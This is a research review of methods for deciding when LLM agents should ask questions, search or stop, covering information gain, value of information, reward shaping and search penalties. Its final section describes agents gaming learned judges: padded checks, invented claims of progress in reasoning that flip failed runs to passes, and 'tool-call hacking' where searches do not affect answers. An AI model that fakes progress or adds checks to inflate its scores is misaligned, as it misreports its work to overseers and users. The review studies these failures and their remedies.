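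The advantage over frontier models is less certain than the 2.5-fold difference suggests. Igoe and colleagues measured every method's gains with a version of Ibis0, which favours a method that chooses experiments expected to change Ibis0's beliefs. In the drug experiments, the calculation and the best frontier model were statistically tied. When the researchers measured how much probability each method finally gave to the truth, the calculation needed 30–40% fewer experiments than random choice to reach the same level, but was only slightly ahead of prompted Opus 5. Its advantage may be smaller on this measure because entropy also falls when a model becomes confident of something false.

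Models also overreacted to evidence on the benchmark. When a result leads a calibrated model to multiply its odds for a hypothesis by ten, the true odds should be ten times higher than in cases where the model barely changed its odds. For the untrained Qwen3 model answering without reasoning, they were only about 1.35 times higher. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also overreacted, but less. The best version of Ibis0 was close to correct, at about 7.8 times. The version used to measure the gains was at about 2.6 times, so some of the bits it recorded may have been overreaction.

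If a model overreacts to evidence, the EIG calculated from its predictions will be too high. In the example above, if the model moved to 0.95 or 0.2 instead of 0.8 or 0.3, the calculated EIG would rise from 0.18 to 0.45 bits. If every experiment's EIG is inflated similarly, the calculation can still pick the best experiment. But an agent that compares the estimates with the cost of experimenting will keep experimenting for too long. Igoe and colleagues gave all experiments the same cost and didn't test stopping.

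### Adding stakes and costs

An agent that has to decide when to stop can calculate VoI from the same kinds of prediction, but it also needs to know what each final action would be worth. Suppose a correct guess among the five equally likely animals scores 1 and a wrong guess scores 0. Guessing immediately scores 0.2 on average. After "Is it domesticated?", the guesser has either three animals left or two, and the average score is 3/5 × 1/3 + 2/5 × 1/2 = 0.4. The question's VoI is the difference, 0.2, so it is worth asking if each question deducts 0.05 from the score. If a correct guess scored 10, the question's VoI would be 2.

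"Does it live in the sea?" also has a VoI of 0.2, because 1/5 × 1 + 4/5 × 1/4 = 0.4. VoI for a single question therefore ranks the two equally, although the first question is a better start to a longer game, as its higher EIG indicates. Looking only one step ahead can also make an agent stop too early, as in the checksum example.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turned the one-step calculation into a general method for deciding whether to ask a user a question. The model estimates the probability of each thing the user might want and predicts the possible answers to each question. It then re-estimates those probabilities assuming each answer in turn. The program uses these estimates to calculate each question's net value, and asks the question with the highest value if that value is positive.

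The researchers tested the VoI method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, flight recommendations and online shopping. The main alternatives asked a fixed number of questions or continued until the model's confidence passed a threshold, and the researchers tuned these settings for each task and penalty per question. The VoI method needed no such tuning and matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It also took the stakes into account. With the same penalty per question, it kept asking about a medical diagnosis worth 10 points for several rounds after the confidence-threshold method had stopped.

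However, it asked too much when questions were expensive. These are the average rewards for Gemini 2.5 Flash on a mixture of animal guessing and medical diagnosis:

| Cost per question | VoI method | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (asks nothing) |

In the last row, the agent would have done better by never asking. If its estimates had been correct, it would have asked only when it expected a net gain, so its average couldn't have fallen below that of acting immediately. Unless the result is due to chance, the estimates were too high. The agent could have made this error by overreacting to the imagined answers, but Dong and colleagues didn't test this. They found that the models' probabilities were less well calibrated for medical diagnosis, which had higher stakes, than for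 animals.

Dong and colleagues gave their agents a fixed set of possible actions and questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to requests where the agent has to write its own questions and answers. In its method, REVOIR, the model proposes several meanings the user might have in mind and rates how well each fits the conversation. It also predicts the user's reply to each question, drafts a response based on that reply, and scores how well the draft would serve each possible meaning. The program averages these scores, subtracts a penalty for asking, and asks a question only if the result is higher than the value of responding immediately.

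REVOIR therefore still uses a learned judge, but only to score how well a particular response would satisfy a particular intention. REVOIR then calculates the value of a question from the change in those scores.

The researchers compared REVOIR with a version that used EIG and another that asked until its uncertainty fell below a threshold. On ambiguous factual questions with GPT-5.4-mini, the three were similarly accurate, but the other two asked between 1.3 and 2.8 times as many questions. We would expect this from the definitions, because resolving an ambiguity is worth little if the same response would satisfy the user either way.

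In another version of the test, the user could correct a wrong answer. Answering then also gathers information, because a correction reveals what the user meant. With a small Llama model, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total when corrections were allowed.

The test was also run with GPT-5.4-mini deciding for itself when to ask for clarification. It rarely asked except at the lowest levels of reasoning effort, and its accuracy didn't improve steadily with more reasoning. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues infer that the model used the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to consider whether it had understood the question.

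REVOIR also did well on simulated cooking tasks in which the user had unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. When its prompt included examples of other users, it satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, while a model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an agent that always asked, but it asked one eleventh as many questions.

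Language models played the users in all these tests. In the factual test, REVOIR's internal judge also worked much like the judge that scored the final answers, so the two may have shared some errors. People agreed with the scoring judge about the quality of 41 of the 57 answers they checked.

### Training a model to do without the calculation

Calculating at every step is slow, so researchers have tried to train models to make the same choices without it. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), Li, Chang and Garcia trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate a conventional program that keeps track of every possible hidden state, or an approximation to them, and always asks the question with the highest EIG. They trained the model on recordings of the program playing thousands of practice games.

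The improvement was large. The model's success rate rose from 0% to 93% in a puzzle whose hidden state is a set of three logic circuits. In a word-guessing game, the average number of attempts fell from 32 to 3.4. In a film recommendation task, the model chose the user's best film 34.5% of the time, up from 3.2%.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the model needed to learn the teacher's beliefs or only its questions. For the circuits, the questions were enough, because their answers make up most of the solution. For the films, a model trained only on the teacher's questions and final choices succeeded 8.5% of the time. A program that analysed the model's transcripts could often identify the best film, so its questions had gathered much of the necessary information. The model couldn't do that analysis itself until it was trained to write out its estimate of the user's tastes. A judge that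 scored only the questions would have missed this weakness.

The skill did not transfer to other tasks. The model had learned procedures for particular puzzles rather than a general way to find informative questions. When Li and colleagues trained it on two of the puzzles and tested it on the third, it did no better than the untrained model, whichever puzzle they left out.

Hartmann and colleagues trained Qwen models to play twenty questions by rewarding them for EIG and for identifying the target quickly, instead of having them imitate a teacher. The trained models ran 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM because they asked questions directly. The 7-billion-parameter model more than doubled its success rate on new categories, but the 14-billion-parameter model improved by only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. The researchers haven't yet separated the effect of EIG from that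 of the reward for success.

They also tested the models on medical cases in which the agent questions a patient before choosing an answer. After training, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6%, and the larger one's from 54.1% to 54.2%. The smaller model committed to wrong answers less often, while the larger one did so slightly more often. Neither this study nor Li and colleagues' gives much reason to expect that a model trained to ask good questions in one game will ask good ones elsewhere.

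Alternatively, models may do the calculation themselves when they need it. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested whether models update their beliefs correctly, partly in a simulated laboratory with invented types of protein. Models generally broke Bayes' rule when they updated without reasoning. Those that could reason and run code came close to the correct probabilities, even in problems with no exact formula. A capable agent may therefore not need a separate program to manage its beliefs. However, the simulated laboratory specifies the possible proteins and how they affect each experiment's results, whereas an agent investigating a software fault has to work out the possible causes and their effects itself.

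### What calculation cannot repair

If the truth isn't among the hypotheses, the calculation can't capture the value of the evidence that would reveal it. A database agent that never considers a corrupt backup will expect every test of the backup to pass, so it will value all those tests at zero. In twenty questions, an agent can try again after a wrong guess shows that its list of hypotheses was incomplete, but the database agent might find out only after it has lost the data.

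Even with the right hypotheses, the calculation can be wrong if their probabilities are wrong. BED-LLM gives all its hypotheses equal weight, which is reasonable in a guessing game but not when one of them is a rare disaster. Suppose a backup has a 2% chance of being corrupt, which makes a perfect check worth 2, and the check costs 4. If "corrupt" is one of 15 equally weighted hypotheses, its probability becomes 6.7%, and the check appears to be worth 6.7. If "corrupt" isn't on the list, the check appears to be worth nothing. REVOIR and the method of Dong and colleagues allow unequal weights, but the model has to supply them.

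Wrong predictions of answers are a different problem because they affect both the choice of question and what the agent learns from the reply. Suppose the user is thinking of a horse and says that it isn't a farm animal. The model in the earlier example was certain that the answer for a horse would be yes, so the program would rule out the correct hypothesis. BED-LLM still beat direct prompting when a different language model answered its questions, which is some evidence that it tolerates such mismatches. People may differ from the model's predictions in other ways, for example by misunderstanding a question.

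Choosing the highest of many uncertain estimates also makes an agent more likely to continue when it should stop. Suppose 15 questions each have a true net value of −1, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average about +0.7 and will be positive more than nine times in ten, so the agent will nearly always ask another question even though none is worth asking. Generating more candidates makes this mistake more likely. If the questions differed in value, the same estimates could still help the agent choose between them.

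Reducing these errors takes more computation. In the 100 animal games with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, BED-LLM took about two and a half hours, compared with 26 minutes for asking the model directly and 45 minutes for letting it pick from the candidates. A small set of hypotheses may be enough to rank questions. In one celebrity game, Choudhury and colleagues found that 10 hypotheses put five questions in the same order as 85 did. The estimates themselves took longer to settle, so an agent that uses them to decide whether a question is worth asking may need more hypotheses. Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on the step. Hundreds of predictions are easy to justify before an irreversible database migration, but they can use more resources than the web search they are meant to evaluate.

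## Does rewarding information-seeking teach agents to ask well and stop in time?

A trained agent can act on what it has learned instead of calculating the value of information at every step. In principle, an outcome reward could teach it everything it needs. If the reward is the value of the final result minus a penalty for each search and question, the agent that maximizes it will search or ask only when the expected benefit exceeds the penalty. But outcome rewards usually leave out these penalties, and agents trained on them can fail to learn to ask well even when no penalty is needed.

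### When only the result earns a reward

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, trained small language models on tasks where the agent has to question someone before it answers. In one task, MediQ, the agent reads a short description of a patient, questions the simulated patient and chooses an answer to a multiple-choice medical question. The researchers counted the new clinical facts each question drew out and measured how far each reply moved the agent's confidence towards the correct answer. The outcome reward rose during training, but the number of new facts per question stayed flat or fell.

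They call this "information self-locking". It can happen in the database example if an agent postpones the migration whatever the quick test finds. The test is worth 7 to an agent that uses the result but nothing to this one, so training does not reinforce testing. An agent that rarely tests also has few chances to learn how to use the results. Zou and colleagues prove a version of this under several assumptions. Near the locked state, an outcome reward can improve the agent's questions only in proportion to how well it already uses evidence. Its use of evidence also improves slowly when it is weak at both asking questions and using the answers.

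They tested the explanation by keeping the agent's questions the same and letting something better at using evidence, such as a frontier model, interpret the replies. The correlation between informative questions and reward became much stronger. In another test, they replaced every reply in MediQ with "Unknown":

| | Real replies | Only "Unknown" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.25 | 30.50 | 10.75 |
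| After training | 61.00 | 55.50 | 5.50 |

After training, the patient's real replies raised the agent's score by about half as much as before. Training raised the score by 25 points when the patient answered "Unknown" to every question and by less than 20 when the replies were real, so the agent probably learned mostly how to guess from the initial description. However, some of the untrained agent's larger drop without real replies may have come from confusion at a patient who always answers "Unknown", rather than from missing information.

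Their remedy, AREW, labels each question +1 if the reply reveals new evidence and −1 if it doesn't. It can also label each change in the agent's stated beliefs by whether confidence in the correct answer rose or fell. Training then moves credit from the negative steps to the positive ones. If three questions reveal something and one doesn't, the three each gain λ/3 and the other loses λ, where λ sets the adjustment's strength. The adjustments cancel out within a run, and the outcome reward stays the same.

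AREW beat ordinary training in 27 of 28 comparisons across two models and seven tasks. With both kinds of label, the Qwen model gained 10.8 points on MediQ, and its score on a task about inferring a user's preferences rose from 18.3 to 80.3. The size of that second gain is uncertain because results probably vary a lot between runs. Flipping 10% of the labels at random lowered the score to 40.0, but flipping 20% lowered it only to 65.0. With half of them flipped, the labels carried no information, yet the score was still 30.3, well above ordinary training.

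AREW addresses how well agents ask but not when they stop. A question that reveals a new but irrelevant fact still earns +1. If every question in a run reveals something, there are no negative steps to take credit from, so nothing discourages the agent from asking more.

Agents also leave evidence unused outside such training experiments. Engländer (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions in the environments of two agent benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks in a command line, agents found the solutions in 79–81% of runs but used them in only 37–50%. On AppWorld, agents saw documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in more than 90% of attempts but used the command in fewer than 7%. Agents might have avoided the planted solutions because using them looked like cheating, so these figures may overstate how often agents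 overlook what they find. But the settings that made agents use the solutions most also gave the best results on the unmodified benchmarks, which suggests that agents left some solutions unused because they failed to react to unexpected information.

### Paying for steps that a judge approves

One way to reward inquiry directly is to have a judge label each step. In *CriticSearch*, Zhang and colleagues give a language model the whole run and the correct answer, and it marks each search Good or Bad. The Good searches in a run share one unit of credit equally. Training combines this credit with the usual outcome advantage, and weights of 0.25 and 0.75, respectively, worked best.

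An agent can't raise its total credit by adding more Good searches, because they all split one unit of credit. But a Bad search is penalized only lightly. In a successful run with an outcome advantage of 1, two Good searches and one Bad one, each Good search gets 0.25 × ½ + 0.75 × 1 = 0.875, and the Bad one gets 0.75. Training therefore reinforces the redundant search almost as strongly as the useful ones.

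The method did improve answers. The table shows the average percentage of exactly correct answers on four sets of questions that need several facts:

| Judge | 3-billion-parameter agent | 7-billion-parameter agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 35.3 |
| Same size as the agent | 34.3 | 38.4 |
| 30 billion parameters | 36.5 | 37.7 |

A larger judge helped the smaller agent. It also helped the larger agent on three of the four question sets, but that agent's average fell because of Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions. Without access to the correct answer, the same-size judge still raised the larger agent's average to 36.6, so more than half of the gain depended on giving the judge that answer.

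Zhang and colleagues also compared the labels with human labels on 20 runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's labels matched the human labels about 80% of the time, and labeling every step with the final outcome matched them least often. This is evidence that the labels describe which searches people consider useful, but the comparison didn't test whether those searches were worth the extra steps.

He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Search-R2*, use a judge to mark each retrieved passage as useful or not. Their reward is

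R = correct × (1 + share of passages judged useful),

where "correct" is 1 or 0, so an agent can't earn anything for good evidence if its answer is wrong.

Suppose each search returns three passages. A correct run with one search and two useful passages earns 1.67. If the agent searches again and all three new passages are useless, the share of useful passages falls to 2/6 and the reward to 1.33. If two of the three are useful, the reward stays at 1.67, even if the agent already had enough to answer. The reward therefore discourages searches that return useless passages, but it doesn't discourage unnecessary searches that return useful ones. An agent that can answer from memory may earn more by searching first, because useful passages add to its reward.

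Most of *Search-R2*'s improvement came from a component that finds the step where a run went wrong and regenerates the rest. Adding the passage reward raised average accuracy by 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 points for models of 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. When GPT-5.1 compared 700 pairs of runs, it rated the full system's searches as less redundant and better timed than those of an agent trained only on outcomes. This comparison assesses how well the agent searches, but it relies on another learned judge and doesn't isolate the effect of the passage reward.

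### Paying for progress towards the correct answer

Another approach measures how much each search raises the probability of the correct answer. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, known as IGPO, use the agent's own probabilities. After each search, a program computes the probability p that the agent would give the correct answer, averaging the logarithms over the answer's tokens. The reward for search t is

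rₜ = log pₜ − log pₜ₋₁.

The final answer earns a separate reward for how well its words match the correct one (F1). These are the average F1 scores on seven question sets:

| Reward | 3-billion-parameter agent | 7-billion-parameter agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Information gain only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both | 48.9 | 60.2 |

These are large gains in accuracy, but they don't show that the reward correctly values searches. When all the attempts at a question earn the same outcome reward, almost any extra reward that differs between them would restart learning. *CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) explains a related method this way. Trained with an outcome reward alone, a small Qwen model ended up producing only malformed answers. Every attempt then earned the same penalty, so training could no longer correct the model. Adding a reward for information gain prevented this. The total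 gain averaged 4.06 in runs with a correct answer and 2.10 in runs with a wrong one, so even failed runs often found evidence for the right answer. The experiment used one model, one dataset and two attempts per question.

IGPO can penalize an agent for discovering that a question is ambiguous. One training question was "Who is the author of Childhood?" The agent found Nathalie Sarraute, who wrote a book with that title, but the dataset listed a different author, so the search received a reward of −0.81. Wang and colleagues often observed this pattern in the training data. As with the two Kevin McCarthys, the useful response would have been to ask the user which book they meant.

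The logarithm also makes the reward differ from decision quality. Raising the probability of the correct answer from 0.001 to 0.01 gets the same reward as raising it from 0.1 to 1, although the agent would probably still answer wrongly after the first increase. *OASES* avoids this by having the model answer the question after each search and rewarding the change in the answer's score. This change is a realised gain in what the outcome reward measures, so its average is close to VoI for a user who values answers the same way. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) does the same but has a separate model write the answers.

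*OASES* also trains its model to give better answers from partial evidence. Lacking this skill causes self-locking, so the design may help with both problems. Other variants define progress differently. For example, *InfoPO* credits a turn if the feedback changes what the agent is likely to do next.

### Why a longer path earns nothing extra

Rewards for changes in probability have a useful property. If an agent makes n searches, its total reward is

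(log p₁ − log p₀) + (log p₂ − log p₁) + … + (log pₙ − log pₙ₋₁) = log pₙ − log p₀.

Each intermediate term is added once and subtracted once, so the sum telescopes to the last term minus the first. Suppose one search raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.1 to 0.8. The agent earns log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the agent instead goes from 0.1 to 0.4, is misled and falls to 0.2, and then reaches 0.8, it earns 2 − 1 + 2 = 3 bits. *OASES* points out that its rewards telescope too. An agent can't earn more by learning the same thing in more steps, as it could if the reward were the plain distance between beliefs.

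Telescoping removes the incentive to draw out an investigation, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to end one. A search that changes nothing earns 0, which is no worse than stopping. For a calibrated agent, the expected gain from a search is its EIG about the answer, which is never negative, so any search that might help is better than stopping. To maximise this reward, the agent should keep searching until it reaches its tool-call limit or has nothing left to learn.

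Potential-based shaping is the general theory of such rewards. A developer picks a function φ, called the potential, that gives every state a number, and adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less if it is below 1. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding such a term leaves the optimal policy unchanged, a result that *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) restates for language models. With γ = 1, the added rewards sum to the final potential minus the initial one. If the potential is set to 0 when the run ends, the sum is minus the initial potential, which the agent can't influence.

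IGPO uses log p as its potential but never resets it to 0. The agent keeps log pₙ − log p₀ as a bonus on top of its outcome reward, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. The bonus and the outcome reward usually favour the same behaviour, since both are higher when the agent has good evidence for the correct answer. But the agent can still get a little more reward by strengthening the evidence for an answer it would have given anyway.

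*TIPS* (Xie et al.) uses potential-based reward shaping, with the potential based on the probability a separate teacher model assigns to the correct answer. It reports that this raised exact-match accuracy by 11.8% relative to PPO, a standard training method. It also describes the shaping as policy-invariant, meaning that it does not change which policy is best under the original reward. So if the outcome reward does not penalize searching, adding the shaping will not make the best policy search less.

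### What discounting and normalisation change

IGPO's rewards telescope only when γ = 1. Shaping requires γφ(s′) − φ(s), but IGPO takes the plain difference φ(s′) − φ(s) and discounts it afterwards. With γ = 0.9, an agent that gains 3 bits and loses them on the next step earns 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.3, even though it ends up where it started. Wang and colleagues set γ to 1, so their experiments don't have this problem.

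They do normalise the gains, however. For each question, the program pools the gains from every search in every attempt, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ. The total for an attempt with n searches becomes

(log pₙ − log p₀ − nμ) / σ.

The new term, nμ, depends on the number of searches. It penalizes each search by μ if the average gain is positive and rewards each search if the average gain is negative.

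For example, suppose one attempt makes a single search that gains 3 bits, and another makes the same search followed by two that gain nothing. The four gains are 3, 3, 0 and 0, with a mean and standard deviation of 1.5. After normalisation, the short attempt earns 1 and the long one earns 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so normalisation penalises the needless searches. Now suppose the shared search is misleading and loses 3 bits. The mean becomes −1.5, the short attempt earns −1, and the long one earns −1 + 1 + 1 = 1, so normalisation rewards the same needless searches. Neither the penalty nor the reward depends on the resources a search uses.

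In *A2TGPO*, Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) compare each search only with searches at the same position in other attempts at the same question, because a search that finds a lot leaves less for later ones to find. In both examples above, the two opening searches would tie, and the extra searches would score 0 because they would have nothing to be compared with. This removes the accidental penalty and the accidental bonus, but also the only pressure to stop. With more attempts, the mean and standard deviation differ between positions, so the totals still don't telescope exactly. The method improved on earlier ones by an average of about 1.7 points.

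Hu and colleagues' training reward doesn't telescope either, although they prove that an idealised version based on entropy does. They compare the agent's probability of the correct answer after each search with its probability given no evidence, and average the results over the run. Averaging stops the reward from growing with the number of searches, but it can undervalue a search that prepares for a later one. One of their questions asks where the band behind the album *Love Bites* was formed. The agent has to find out that the band is Buzzcocks before it can search for the city, Bolton. If the first search barely raises the probability of "Bolton", it lowers the average, even though the second search depends on it.

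They also report one of the few results that separate finding evidence from using it. On WebDetective, a benchmark of long searches, their 3-billion-parameter agent gathered sufficient knowledge for 89% of questions but answered only 30% correctly. A comparable agent trained without the information reward gathered enough for 88% and answered 26.5% correctly. GPT-5-Chat gathered enough for 58% but answered 29.5% correctly. More searching would have helped the small agents little, because they failed to use most of what they found.

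### Do agents stop in time?

Most of the results above measure final accuracy. An agent that answers correctly after ten searches gets the same score as one that needed two, so these results can't show whether an agent stops in time. The "Unknown" test and WebDetective come closer, because they measure what agents do with information, but neither weighs that information against the effort of getting it.

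*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) does count costs. Its measure, Tokens Per Correctness, is the average cost of a response divided by the proportion of responses that are correct. For a question q, the cost is

g + 0.25x + 500S,

where g is the number of tokens the model generates, x is the number it reads, and S is the number of searches. The weights reflect typical prices. The test includes unanswerable questions that closely resemble answerable ones, for which the right response is to decline to answer. Searching made models worse at recognising these questions. An ideal agent couldn't be harmed by free information in this way, but a real one may take a plausible page as grounds for an answer.

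A low cost per correct answer suggests efficiency, but it doesn't show that a model's inquiry is calibrated, because it leaves out the value of being right. Suppose a model answers from memory at a cost of 300 and is right half the time, for a cost of 600 per correct answer. One search adds 1,000 to the cost and raises accuracy to 60%, so the cost per correct answer rises to about 2,170. The search makes this measure worse, but it is worth making whenever a correct answer is worth more than 10,000, because it adds 10 percentage points of accuracy for 1,000.

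Some developers have added penalties to the training reward. *StepSearch* (2025) combines a reward for useful new information with a penalty for redundancy. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) combines a reward for correct answers with two penalties on search behaviour, which are meant to make the agent stop once it has enough information. In principle, a penalty is the right solution, as long as it is in the same units as the value of a correct answer.

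As with the backup checks earlier, GRPO can distort even a correct search penalty because it divides by the standard deviation. Suppose it samples eight attempts at a question, all of them correct, and each search lowers the reward by 0.01. Four attempts use two searches and get 0.98, and the other four use three and get 0.97. The standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Right and wrong answers would get about the same advantages if half the attempts failed, so GRPO reinforces saving one search as strongly as answering correctly. If all eight attempts are wrong, the ones that gave up soonest get +1, which teaches the agent to abandon difficult questions early.

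This would happen often. More than 40% of the groups in Liu and colleagues' training runs had identical outcome rewards, so the charge alone would determine what the agent learned from them. Leaving out the division would keep the charge in proportion.

A fall in the number of searches is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned when to stop. *Search-E1* (2026), for example, trains a search agent to imitate a teacher that has seen part of a reference solution. When the teacher saw more of the solution, it could predict the answer without searching. Searches then fell from 2.12 to 1.38 per run, and their quality fell by 8.1 points. An agent that copies this teacher will stop searching when the teacher would, but without knowing the answer.

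Even a well-designed penalty for seeking information teaches an agent when to stop only for the stakes it was trained on. The question sets in these experiments give every correct answer the same value. An agent trained on them could learn how much to check a typical trivia answer, but it would have no reason to check a date more carefully when the user plans to carve it on a gravestone. To teach that, developers would have to vary the stakes during training and tell the agent what they are.

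## Can an agent earn the reward by looking thorough?

Even a well-chosen penalty for searching works only if the rest of the reward reflects what the searches achieved. A learned judge often has to infer that from a transcript, where a check that could have changed the decision may look much like one that couldn't. An agent might raise its score by adding checks, making its work sound more impressive or putting more into its final report, without learning anything that helps the user. Whether training produces such agents depends on how much the appearance of thoroughness affects the judge's scores and on what the agent learns from them.

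### Padding and invented progress

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tested whether a judge favors longer answers by appending repeated sentences to reference answers in four languages, which made each answer longer and worse. The judge, a compressed version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, chose the padded answer over the original in 7.5% of comparisons in English, 17.5% in Arabic and Swahili, and 25% in Hindi. Guessing would give 50%, so the padding usually counted against an answer. Each figure comes from only 40 comparisons based on ten answers, so the differences between languages may be due to chance.

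*BabelJudge* also defines a test for agents, which appends redundant steps to a run and measures how often a judge prefers the longer version. KC published results only for text, and these may not carry over to agent runs, because a judge can spot a repeated sentence more easily than a fourth search that differs slightly from the third.

An agent can also describe its steps more favourably instead of adding more. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) isolates this effect in 800 runs by web agents, using a language model to rewrite the agent's stated reasoning at every step but leaving the actions and screenshots unchanged. In one run, the agent had to find a hot spring package starting on 30 March but clicked 31 March by mistake. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly judged the run a failure, but judged it a success when the rewritten reasoning included the false claim that the agent had selected 30 March.

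The nine judges differed widely in how often they made such errors. For four of them, the table shows the percentage of failed runs they passed with the original reasoning, and how many percentage points this rose when the reasoning described invented progress. The last column shows the increase when the prompt warned the judge not to trust the agent's thoughts blindly.

| Judge | Failed runs passed, original reasoning | Increase with invented progress | Increase with a warning |
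|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 6.4% | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.6% | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 27 points | 18 points |
| Pixtral-12B | 41.9% | 36 points | 32 points |

GPT-5-mini passed 7.8% of failed runs with the original reasoning and was also among the judges more resistant to altered reasoning. Altered reasoning raised the share of failed runs that GLM-4.1V passed by 20 to 30 percentage points, and both GLM-4.1V and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model ended up passing more than half. A judge's accuracy on the original runs didn't predict its resistance. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 had almost the same overall accuracy score on those runs, but invented progress misled GPT-4o far more often.

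Sounding careful helped an agent less than claiming progress. Making the reasoning slow and analytical had the smallest effect of the five rewriting strategies, while a confident tone added 5 to 10 points. Still, some judges accepted effort in place of a result. One judge passed an agent that browsed a cruise website extensively but never reported the durations the user wanted.

An agent that gathers information can most easily look thorough by claiming a check it never made. A penalty for each search can't discourage this, because an invented check uses no search.

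The available fixes make judges stricter but not much better at telling real progress from invented progress. Removing the agent's reasoning or strongly warning the judge made judges up to 30–40% less likely to reverse a correct verdict of failure, but they also recognised 10 to 20 percentage points fewer of the real successes. Taking a majority vote helped a little. Invented progress raised GPT-4o's rate of false passes by about 93% in relative terms with four judgements per run, and by 84% with 32.

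Changing the judge's instructions has also had mixed results in tests on tool calls. *AgentJudgeBench* found that structured rubrics improved judges' agreement with a reference by up to 6.5 points, though not for every combination of judge and agent. Asking the judges to reason step by step made almost no difference. Letting a judge examine the agent's intermediate work may be more promising. *trajectory-judge* (2026) cites earlier evidence that such judges outperform ordinary language-model judges.

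### How a small bias becomes a policy

A bias that barely matters when a judge evaluates ordinary runs can determine what an agent learns. Suppose an agent's first check is worth 0.20 of a correct answer, its second 0.02, and any others nothing. Each check uses resources worth 0.03. The judge estimates all of this correctly but also adds 0.04 for every visible check.

| Checks | True net value | Judge's score |
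|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 20 | −0.38 | 0.42 |

The best number of checks is one. Each check after the second lowers the true value by 0.03 but raises the judge's score by 0.01, so an agent trained on this judge should learn to keep checking until it reaches its limit.

The size of the bias matters mainly relative to the cost of a check. If the judge added 0.02 per check instead of 0.04, the second check would still raise the score by 0.01, but the third would lower it by 0.01. The agent would then make only one unnecessary check and lose 0.01 in true value. At 0.04, every further check raises the score, so the agent has no incentive to stop.

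An evaluation of the untrained agent could easily miss the problem. If the agent's runs contain one to three checks, always choosing the run with the highest score loses at most 0.04. Training then moves the agent towards run lengths that the evaluation never included. As the previous section showed, GRPO can also magnify score differences as small as 0.01.

One solution is to limit the reward an agent can earn for checking. A rubric can award points once for verifying the main claim, however many checks the agent makes. This keeps the agent from earning unlimited reward by adding unnecessary checks, but the agent can still look for the easiest action that the judge will accept as verification.

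### Searches that do not affect the answer

*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes "tool-call hacking", in which an agent searches because training rewards correctly formatted searches and correct answers, even though its reasoning doesn't depend on the results.

Ma and colleagues looked for this behavior in DeepResearcher, an agent trained with rewards for format and correct answers. After they retrained it with more tools, 94.6% of its tool calls were web searches and only 3.2% opened web pages to read them more closely. This suggests a rigid habit, but an agent can overuse one tool and still depend on its results. In a more direct test, they replaced the contents of a tool's response with the word "content", and DeepResearcher carried on as if it had found the information. They report that this pattern was consistent, but they published only one example and no rate.

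Their remedy makes the agent state, after each tool response, whether it was helpful and which results it used. A program then alters the results and checks whether this verdict changes. Let q be the agent's probability of answering "yes, helpful" with the real results, and q′ its probability with the altered ones. If the agent originally said yes, the program replaces the results it cited with unrelated text, and the reward is

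q − q′.

An agent whose probability of "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7, while one that would say yes to anything earns 0. If the agent originally said no, the program inserts a passage that appears relevant and rewards the increase in the probability of "yes", q′ − q, so the agent earns more if it notices the new passage.

The full reward averages this score with two others. One measures whether the agent cites real results in the correct format. The other mainly reflects, early in training, whether a judge thinks the cited evidence supports the answer, and later gives more weight to whether the answer is correct.

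The method improved accuracy. On seven question sets, its 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 67.4 when a language model graded the answers, compared with 60.2 for DeepResearcher retrained with the same tools. When the answers were scored by word overlap with the correct ones, the averages were 57.2 and 52.6. Adding an irrelevant tool also hurt the new agent less, lowering its score on a set of biomedical questions from 45.6 to 43.9, while DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8. However, the new agent had first learned from examples written by GPT-5, so the rewards may not explain the whole improvement. Learning from those examples alone gave an average of 41.9 on the seven question sets.

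The perturbation test shows whether the agent's verdict depends on the evidence, but not whether its answer does. Suppose an agent already knows that the actor Kevin McCarthy was born on 15 February 1914 and searches for the date anyway. It can correctly call a biography of him helpful and an unrelated page unhelpful, while giving the same answer either way. It would earn the full perturbation reward for an unnecessary search. A stronger test would change the date in the biography and check whether the answer changed.

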